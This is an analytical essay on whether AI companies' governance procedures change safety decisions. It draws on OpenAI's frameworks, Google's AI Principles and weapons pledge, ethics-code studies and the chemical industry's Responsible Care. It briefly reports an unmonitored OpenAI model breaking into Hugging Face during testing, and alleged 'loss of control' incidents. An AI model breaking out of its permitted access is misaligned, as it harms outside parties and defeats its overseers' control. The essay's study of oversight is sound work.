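# Which Internal Governance Procedures at AI Developers Change Safety Decisions

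## How an AI company makes a safety decision, and how to tell what changed it

Companies that build advanced AI models decide whether to train each model, whether to let their own staff use it, and whether to offer it to customers and on what terms. A decision like this is a safety decision when it is made at least partly because of the harm the model might do. It can be a refusal to release the model or a smaller step, such as delaying the release by a month or limiting it to selected customers. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at their time.

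AI companies hold much of the control over their safety decisions. They publish principles and safety policies, appoint review groups, set rules on conflicts of interest and give staff ways to object. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether any of these measures changes what a company does. A company with a thorough policy may delay a model because of the policy, because something went wrong that week, or because a rival had fallen behind and there was no longer any hurry.

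### From the training plan to release

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published enough about its process for making safety decisions that an outsider can follow a model through it. Other companies' processes will differ in detail. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share many elements but that each reflects its company's own approach to risk. OpenAI's central document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting. The framework deals with severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

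When a company plans a training run there is no model to test, so the evidence is a forecast. OpenAI's 2025 rules apply mainly to deployments. They also apply to training when staff forecast a severe risk during development, and the company then picks an intermediate version of the model to examine. Forecasts can be badly wrong. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. Cost also affects decisions at this step, since the monitoring that OpenAI then made compulsory for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing bill. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier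 AI training*, published in September 2026, went further and argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour). It described the full version of these documents, a "safety case" like those that aviation and nuclear engineers write, as something to aspire to.

Once there is a model, staff run automated tests with marks fixed in advance. OpenAI gives its faster pace of releases as one reason for relying on these tests. A score above the mark suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that should trigger stated safeguards. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for slower work such as laboratory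 studies and outside testing. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI undertook to halt development until it had specified adequate ones. The group's finding involves a good deal of judgement. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

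Then the company's own staff start to use the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they judged that governance of this step appeared to be absent. Companies have a strong incentive to deploy models internally, since a model that can do AI research may widen its owner's lead over everyone else. OpenAI has since written, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from there to the public. Reviewers look at the model and the safeguards around it. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the result, but OpenAI leaves open who decides when it does not. The internal review matters because staff can give a model a lot of access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*,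 a Chinese news summary of the same post, this can include the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure.

Before a release, staff write a second report on the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate, but it cannot block anything. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. That person also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The board of directors can reverse the decision, and a board committee can demand reports. So the people closest to the evidence only advise, and binding authority, the power to stop an action, lies with the chief executive and the board.

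Competition has the most influence at this last step. OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a "critical risk" model without comparable protections, but only if the change adds no meaningful overall risk, the company announces it publicly and its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. This clause is narrower than Fortune (2025) made it sound when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Still, the same executive who faces the competitive pressure judges whether the company has met the conditions.

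### Five procedures and what each should do

An ethics code is a written statement of principles for staff or a company to follow, usually with no set procedure for applying them. If it works, it works through individual judgement, as when an engineer who has absorbed the code declines a task or objects to it sooner.

In a safety framework, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to a response when it finds them. The *Preparedness Framework* is one example. METR found common elements across such documents, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of oversight. The framework should settle part of the decision before anyone knows how much money a delay will cost. An executive who still wants to go ahead then has to break or rewrite a published rule, which is harder than going ahead when there is no rule.

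Independent review means that people who do not report to the decision makers examine a decision or its evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not meet this definition, because its members are company leaders whom the chief executive appoints. An internal audit team that reports to the board comes closer, and outside reviewers come closer still, depending on their terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that one of them, Apollo Research, said OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but could not ask it to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Review should change a decision by showing the decision maker facts that the company's own staff missed or played down.

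A conflict-of-interest rule requires decision-makers to disclose, limit or remove a personal stake in the outcome. An executive whose shares will rise sharply when a model launches might have to declare them or leave the decision to somebody else. The rule should change who makes the decision or how they weigh the evidence they already have about the model, without adding new evidence. The membership rules for OpenAI's advisory group cover appointment and length of service but not financial stakes.

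An escalation process is a set route for taking a concern to someone with authority to act on it, and it should get the concern there in time. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, any employee can report a suspected violation, and the company promises to track and investigate the report. OpenAI's process does not require it to delay a release during the investigation. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

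### Why adopting a policy is weak evidence

A company can have all five and still make the same decisions it would have made without them. The standard account of how this happens comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, goals and policies) from what its people do all day. It proposed that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy and resources, and not only to coordinate work efficiently, as earlier theorists had assumed. Governments, professions and the public come to regard certain structures as the mark of a responsible organisation, so adopting them brings these benefits whether or not they improve the work.

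When adopted rules get in the way of the work, an organisation loses standing if it drops them and efficiency if it follows them to the letter. It resolves this by decoupling, which means keeping the policy while daily decisions go on as before. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look closely, goals become vague, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan's examples were hospitals that "treat, not cure, patients" and avoid information on cure rates, and schools that play down measures of achievement. They did not regard this as fraud. People in a decoupled organisation may be sincerely committed to it and work hard to make things work out.

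Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling, a gap between formal policy and actual practice, where outsiders find an organisation's output hard to appraise, and they listed research and development units among their cases. Safety at an AI company fits this description because nobody can readily count the disasters that a review prevented. They also predicted that organisations in one industry would look alike on paper and differ in practice, so similar published safety frameworks may not reflect similar practice. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often decoupling occurs, so whether it occurs at a given company has to be checked.

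Outsiders can find it difficult to check even the most basic facts. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Confirming that the team existed would not have shown whether anyone listened to its advice.

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists about 50 practices for leading AI companies and received 51 replies. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that companies should adopt a given practice. Respondents from the companies agreed most strongly, with a mean score of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.16 among academics. This is good evidence that the industry accepts such practices in principle, but the survey did not measure whether any of them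 had changed a decision.

### A test for what changed a decision

To credit a procedure with a decision, an outsider needs to know:

- what the company had planned, ideally from a document that predates the procedure's result;
- what the company then did, including partial changes such as narrower access;
- who could have stopped the action, and whether the people running the procedure were among them;
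- who knew what, and when;
- which rival causes could explain the change, such as an incident, a law, press coverage or commercial interest.

A procedure changed a safety decision if the company would have decided differently without it, all else being equal. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the procedure, so the conclusion is always an inference and can be more or less certain.

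A safety decision usually has several possible causes at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated the Astra model Critical for cyberattacks, the first time the company had given a model that rating. Its rules then required stronger safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reported that the announcement came amid heightened scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had played no part. Both the framework and embarrassment over the break-in gave OpenAI reason to be cautious.

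An invented case shows how to separate the possible causes of a safety decision. A company plans to release a model on 1 May. On 16 April a rival postpones a competing model from May to July. On 20 April an outside reviewer reports that users can get the model's help with cyberattacks by rephrasing a request it has refused, and recommends fixing the problem and testing again. On 23 April security staff discover an intruder on the company's servers. On 25 April the chief executive postpones the release to 1 June.

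All three events came before the decision, so the order of dates alone does little to show what caused it. A draft schedule from 18 April that already listed 1 June would rule out the report and the breach as causes of the new date. Without such a document, the evidence comes mostly from what people did next.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's report | Engineers repair the fault in May and the chief executive waits for the second test | The model goes out on 1 June with the fault still there |
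| Rival's delay | Sales staff argue for June by pointing to the rival; the company spends May adding features | Sales staff fight to keep 1 May, and waiting loses the company a large contract |
| Security breach | Every product on those servers slips, including ones the reviewer never saw | Other products on those servers launch on time |

Suppose the records show that security staff cleared the servers on 12 May and that the model passed its second test on 29 May. The company could not release the model until both had happened, so the second test determined the earliest release date. Without the report, the company would have released the model on about 12 May. It would still have waited until 1 June if the breach had never happened. The report alone therefore caused about twenty days of the delay. Either the report or the breach would have been enough to cause the eleven days before that,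 so it would be wrong to credit them to the reviewer alone.

The role of the rival's postponement is harder to judge, because it made waiting easier without blocking the release. The reviewer could only advise, and the chief executive might have dismissed the same report if a competitor had been about to launch. Earlier releases are the best guide. If she had taken similar advice under pressure before, the review deserves most of the credit for the decision. If she had overruled it every time, the review succeeded only this once, when there was little pressure to launch.

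An outsider would want dated drafts, minutes and test logs to check all this, but companies rarely share them. Even reviewers with unusual access face limits on what they can publish. Under the November 2026 terms that thezvi quoted, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest.

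### Careful companies and unseen decisions

Comparing many companies avoids relying on a single case, but it introduces another bias. Cautious managers may both set up more review boards and delay more releases, so companies with boards would show more delays even if the boards did nothing. The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and began rewriting its framework after a serious incident, and a simple count across companies that had reacted like this would link more procedures with more accidents. Assigning a procedure at random removes the bias. Otherwise, comparing the same company before and after it adopts a procedure helps if little else changed in between, which is unlikely in this industry.

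The other distortion comes from what never becomes public. Outsiders hear about an announced delay, but not about a model that nobody trained because a reviewer objected to the plan, or a warning that a manager read and dismissed. The missing cases include both successes and failures, so their absence could make procedures look weaker or stronger than they are. Disclosure rules do little to fix this. OpenAI committed to publishing test results and its reasoning for major deployments, which leaves out most of what happens to a model it never deploys. Stix and colleagues acknowledged a significant information gap about internal use.

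Courts and investigators later reveal some hidden events. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The figure is a litigant's claim, but if it is even roughly right, anyone judging OpenAI's procedures by its best-known incident has been relying on a very small and unrepresentative sample.

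## Ethics codes: an experiment with software developers, and Google's AI Principles

Of the five procedures, an ethics code takes the least work to adopt, because a company only has to write and publish it. A code is also easier to test than the others, because researchers can choose at random who sees it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports such a test with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The test used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. The ACM intends the code as a basis for ethical decisions, and in 2018 revised it for the first time since 1992.

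### Eleven scenarios, with and without the code

Participants answered a questionnaire in which they had just joined a fictional company as its lead developer. In one version, the company's culture was based on the ACM code. The 29 students and 49 professionals given this version saw a short form of the code and a link to the full text. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then went through the same 11 scenarios in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

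McNamara and colleagues first tried interviewing people about ethical choices in their own work, but found that people might not remember any, or might not want to discuss them face to face. So they took most of the scenarios from questions that programmers had posted on Stack Exchange, an online forum, and adapted the others from an older study of business students. One scenario resembled the dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving car code. A developer who wants to keep working can either download the data to a personal hard drive and continue at home, or stay late at the office. None of the 29 students with the ethics code chose the download, and only 1 of the 34 without it did. Among professionals, 5 of the 49 with the ethics code and 6 of the 56 without it chose the download. Nearly everyone gave the safer answer even without the ethics code, so it had little room to improve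 their answers.

Another scenario left plenty of room for the code to improve answers. It resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars cut their emissions only when the software detected an inspection. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) said they would build software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not (38%). The difference is small, in the wrong direction, and probably due to chance. (The published table labels the answers only A and B, but A must be the option to build the software. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would build it, so if B were that option, at least 19 students would have avoided B, and only 16 did.)

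For each scenario, the researchers used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks the answers from both groups together and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would explain. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the code made no difference. Researchers usually call a p-value below 0.05 significant, but with 11 scenarios there is a good chance that at least one will fall below it by luck. McNamara and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. If only one scenario stands out, its p-value must be below 0.05 divided by 11, or about 0.0045. No scenario met this stricter standard, either for students or for professionals. The researchers also tracked whether students opened the page with the full code, and excluding the two who had apparently spent no time on it did not change the result.

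### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The widest gap in the published counts came from a scenario about intellectual property. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 71% chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who had not. The p-value for this gap alone is about 0.02. The gap may well be a fluke, since 22 comparisons (11 scenarios for each of two groups) should produce about one result below 0.05 by chance. But the experiment was too small to tell a fluke from a real effect of moderate size. With 105 professionals, one uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a code that changes the answers of about 27 people in 100, and for the students the figure is about 35. A code that changed the answers of one developer in ten would probably have gone undetected. McNamara and colleagues acknowledged that a larger sample might have given significant results.

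The experiment also compared the ACM code with a short statement about ethics. Both groups had just read that their employer cared about ethical conduct, and 95% of participants already thought ethical behaviour was important to an organisation's success. The experiment therefore tested what the code's wording adds for people who have already heard that ethics matter. Conditions at AI companies are fairly similar, since few of their engineers can be unaware that their employer claims to care about safety.

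Participants had no manager waiting for an answer and lost nothing by answering badly. They reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, pooled earlier research on unethical choices at work and found, to their surprise, that several factors predicted behaviour better than they predicted intentions. If codes are like those factors, a questionnaire would understate their effect.

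Reading a code once is also very different from how a company might use it over several years, with training and with colleagues who cite it in meetings. In the Volkswagen scenario, the 19 students who mentioned the scandal were less willing to write the cheating software than those who did not (p = 0.013). The experiment did not randomize who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the result is slight evidence that remembering what happened to another company may influence an engineer more than a general principle does.

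### Having a code and enforcing it

Research on corporate codes covers more people and longer periods, though much of it is weaker in design. Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, collected 79 studies. Of these, 35% found that codes worked, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study suggested that a code could do harm. As a director at KPMG Integrity, Kaptein had helped more than 40 companies develop their codes, so he had some reason to want a more favorable result.

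A tally like this counts every study equally, whether it collected 17 questionnaires or 10,000, and mixes very different kinds of evidence. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions of practice. Kaptein and Schwartz did not think that asking people whether their own company's code worked was an adequate way to judge it. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their company's code. Studies of students tended to be more negative, perhaps because researchers often measured decisions immediately after the students had read a code.

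Only four of the 79 studies used more or less objective data. In one of the most elaborate, Mathews compared 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that four federal agencies had brought against them between 1973 and 1980. She found that codes had a slight effect on illegal behaviour, but it was not significant. Her comparison has the same bias as counts of AI companies' procedures, because a company that expects legal trouble has more reason to write a code. Kaptein and Wempe avoided this by following one organisation over time. Six months after Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport introduced a code, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%. This was a real change in behaviour, but anything else the airport changed in those months could have contributed, and careful driving doesn't reduce an employer's sales.

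The more useful evidence separates the code from what a company does with it. Laczniak and Inderrieden gave students simulated office paperwork to handle and found that a code seemed to matter only when it came with sanctions. The Ethics Resource Center, an American research group, found in 1994 that a code without other support worsened employees' perceptions of ethical behaviour at work, while a code with ethics training and an ethics office improved them. Kaptein's *Toward Effective Codes* (2011) compared the existence of a code with its content, how it was communicated, and the support of senior and local managers. Together these factors accounted for 32% of the variation in the unethical behaviour people observed, while the existence of a code alone accounted for very little. Well-run companies tend to have these factors together, so the 32% is not an estimate of what a badly run company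 would gain by adopting them.

According to *Good apples in good barrels*, meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also suggest that strong enforcement of a code reduces unethical behaviour, but this conclusion comes from a limited number of studies. The paper argues that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If so, enforcement would have the least effect on the staff a company worries about most.

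An experiment by Ford and colleagues, which Kaptein and Schwartz describe, most closely matches the situation of an employee who objects to a decision from above. Participants learned that their boss had made a large error in a report that made a break-even project look very profitable. The boss then asked them to sign the wrong version and destroy the real figures. Half the participants were told that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior. Their decisions differed from the other half's by only 3%. Ford and colleagues took this as evidence that codes do not really work. Kaptein and Schwartz replied that it showed only that the manager had more influence than the code. For a safety decision, that is most of what one needs to know, because the person who wants to release a model is usually the boss.

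### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google did try to apply its AI Principles, and had staff whose job was to review projects against them. The principles came out of a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. In April 2018 Google employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's part in it. The petition had about 4,000 signatures and, as The Quint reported, also demanded a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Some employees resigned in May. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports dozens of resignations, while Clubic's *Google face à une fronde interne sur l’usage militaire de son IA* (2026) reports twelve.

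Google said it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published the principles about a week later, on 7 June. So the principles did not cause Google to leave Maven, and there was no process yet for reviewing projects against them. Google's leaders were still willing to work with the military. *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reported that, according to Pichai, work with the armed forces would continue in fields such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Without the protest and the bad publicity that came with it, Google would most likely have renewed. The project continued after Google left. The existing contract ran until 2019, and Clubic reports that Palantir, a data analysis company, then took over the work.

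The protest probably produced the weapons pledge as well, since the petition had asked for one. Google might have published some principles anyway. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that the company had been putting together a patchwork of policies on these questions for years. Pichai's pledge was also narrower than the petition's demand. He ruled out weapons, other technology mainly meant to injure people or directly help injure them, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Software that labels objects in a video arguably falls outside that wording, so it isn't clear that the pledge would have kept Google out of Maven.

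Digital Trends quoted Pichai calling the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions. He did not say how anyone would hold Google to them.

### The reviewers and the facial recognition service

Six months later, Google described a three-level review structure. A responsible innovation team, which included ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and human rights specialists, made the initial assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its uses. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including those that affected several products.

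Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes how the company reviewed projects. Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also looked through a pipeline of new research papers and product ideas. They worked out which principles applied, weighed the scale of possible benefits and harms, and compared the project with earlier decisions, which served as precedents. They then decided whether Google should pursue the project, and could recommend tests or changes. Formally, this gave them more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. But the review was not independent, because the reviewers were Google staff and executives decided the cases with the widest consequences.

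By December 2018 the reviewers had completed more than 100 assessments. Google said that most projects fitted the principles. It changed some, such as research on lip-reading software, where it set out the benefits for people with disabilities and the model's limits to reduce misuse. It held back a few products, such as a general-purpose facial recognition service that other companies could have built into their own software.

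This is the best candidate for a decision that the principles changed. Google postponed offering the service until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) added that it did so "despite potential business opportunities", and three years later it had not reversed the decision. Giving up revenue is better evidence that the principles affected decisions than approving a project that already fitted them. Google could have kept up the appearance of a review process without turning any products down.

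However, nearly all the evidence comes from Google, and its accounts include no dated launch plan or memo from a product team arguing for release. Google could have stopped the service without any ethical review, out of legal caution or doubts about how well the technology worked. The review probably made a difference, because reviewers examined the product and the company then used the case as a precedent for later ones. The size of that difference depends on how strongly anyone at Google wanted to sell the service.

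Review had a more ordinary effect on the lip-reading project. Google went ahead with the work but changed how it described the research and what it warned users about. If reviews mostly lead to changes like these, counting cancelled products will understate their effect, although a new description may not change what anybody does with the research.

### Removing the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the section of its principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, compared the page with earlier screenshots and found that the passage on weapons and other harmful technologies was gone. Google also removed its pledge on surveillance. It instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with its users' goals, social responsibility and widely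 accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users. Governments and standards bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had since published frameworks that companies could use. There was also global competition for leadership in AI, and Google believed that democracies should lead its development and that companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other aims, "supports national security".

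The first two reasons explain why a company might rewrite a seven-year-old document, but only the argument about competition and national security explains why it would drop the ban on weapons in particular. Fortune (2025) pointed to a possible political cause, noting that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Google also had a commercial incentive, because it was competing with Amazon and Microsoft for government contracts. Google's stated reason, the political one and the commercial one all favored dropping the ban, and the public evidence is not enough to tell how much each one mattered. Google did not say that its reviewers had recommended the change.

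Under the old principles, Google would go ahead with a project where it believed the likely benefits substantially outweighed the risks (Google, *AI Principles Progress Update 2023*, 2023), but it also listed applications it would not pursue. The 2025 version keeps the weighing and drops the list, so Google now judges a weapons contract the same way as any other. Google also said that it would consider whether a customer needed custom research or could use widely available technology. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* called the remaining reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is harsh, since reviewers could in principle still reject a contract on those grounds, but employees who object can no longer cite a rule that the contract plainly breaks.

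Google's removal of the old pledge is one argument that the pledge had some effect. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, a company would be expected to keep an inconvenient policy on display and ignore it. Google instead deleted the pledge, which brought bad publicity it could have avoided by leaving the page alone. Its leaders may have expected the pledge to get in the way of contracts they wanted, or to give staff and journalists something to quote against them. They could also have deleted it as a signal to Washington, in which case the pledge need not have blocked anything. Either way, the executives it was supposed to restrain could delete it without anyone else's consent, and no penalty followed.

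Military work grew after the change. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for its staff that runs on Google's Gemini model, and in March 2026 it began to use Gemini agents on unclassified work. When Google then negotiated over the use of its AI on classified networks, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). The signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, and the letter was sent on 27 April. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

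The loss of the pledge is at most part of the reason the 2026 protest failed. The 2018 protest succeeded before any pledge existed, with more than six times as many signatures. By 2026 Google also had a large defence business to protect, and the Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for refusing to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI. OpenAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Google therefore had more to lose by refusing than it did in 2018.

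Google's leaders do not seem to regard the new contracts as a break with the principles. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, a researcher who opposed the deal from inside the company, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". Turner is a party to the dispute, but if his report is correct, staff and management now read the same document in opposite ways, and management uses its own reading to decide on contracts.

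Clubic reported that Google had proposed contract terms prohibiting domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control. The employees who signed the letter thought such terms could not be enforced. On a network physically cut off from the internet, Google cannot see users' prompts, the model's answers or what users do with those answers. Enforcing a limit on use, whether it is in a contract or a set of principles, then depends on the customer reporting its own breaches.

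## Published industry commitments: Responsible Care and the Seoul AI commitments

Google made its weapons pledge alone, so it could drop the pledge without any other company's agreement. Companies can also make promises jointly, through a trade association or at a government summit. A joint promise ought to be harder to ignore, because one company's bad conduct damages the reputation of the others and gives them a reason to object. The chemical industry is a good test of this because, since 1987, American plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners promised anything.

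### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 favourable opinion of chemical companies in the United States fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people who lived near a plant distinguished between companies. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environment programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

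The codes specified what companies had to set up, but not how clean they had to be. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

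King and Lenox compared Responsible Care members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports from 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. To add up emissions of different chemicals, they weighted each chemical by the inverse of the amount that triggers emergency reporting after a spill. The trigger is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size, separately for each sector and year, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They counted a firm as improving if the average of this difference across its plants fell from one year to the next.

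Responsible Care members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, but that estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The data are therefore weak evidence that membership did harm, and they provide no evidence that it helped.

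The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over those years. A member could therefore have published impressive figures and credited Responsible Care, even though firms outside the programme were improving at least as fast. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped non-members by drawing public attention to them. If so, comparing the two groups would understate its benefit. Lenox later attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, The Duke Chronicle, 2002).

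Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that King and Lenox had not dealt properly with firms' choice to join. That choice could bias the comparison in either direction, because some firms may join for help with stubborn pollution and others to get publicity for cleanup they already planned. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for pressures that push a firm to join but don't directly affect the plant being measured. For example, regulators in New Jersey might press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care would then cost Dow less, and if it joined, its Louisiana plant would become part of the programme too. New Jersey's regulators have no authority in Louisiana, so a change at the Louisiana plant should be due to membership.

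This reasoning fails if Dow copies its new equipment from one plant to the other. But copying would make membership look better, and the estimates were unfavourable. An early version of the analysis, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in pollution per employee, and several of its calculations showed a 7–9% rise in toxicity-weighted air pollution. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Emissions across the whole sample were falling by about 4% a year, so that gap equals about four years of progress. The estimates vary too much to establish the size of the effect, but none shows that membership reduced pollution.

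King and Lenox suggested that a pollution programme might increase pollution because membership works like insurance. A member can point to the programme when regulators or campaigners complain, then put less effort into cutting pollution once the pressure eases.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Across 2,963 plants over the same years, it reduced accidents by an estimated total of about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%, after also allowing for firms' choice to join. Matching members' plants with similar non-member plants gives a reduction of only 0.66 per 100, so the size of this effect is uncertain too. Members may have followed the advice that saved them money and neglected the rest, since an accident damages the company's own plant and stops production, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

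### What outside auditors added

By 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had decided to change the programme. The industry replied to its critics in The Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, along with a security programme that third parties would verify. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) dates the start of outside certification to 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

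Responsible Care auditors check for decoupling, though they don't use that term. The American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance* describes how they read a company's records, observe its workplaces and interview staff to see whether people follow the company's own procedures. A national accreditation board oversees the auditing firms. Companies must renew their certificates every three years, and the Council can take action against those that fail to meet their audit obligations.

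Even so, certification had no visible effect on pollution or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible difference between the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 and the change at other plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed a small benefit.

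The most likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems rather than emission levels. A company with an excellent procedure for setting pollution targets could pass even if the targets were very easy to meet. Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for an auditor to improve. Certification of this kind is sometimes useful, however. Vidovic et al. cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others did.

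King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's self-regulation body. The Institute twice showed its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry's review contributed to a binding decision because the regulator had the power to close a plant. No regulator backs Responsible Care's auditors in this way, and the evidence about pollution suggests that Responsible Care's members would have made much the same decisions without the program.

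### What AI developers promised in Seoul

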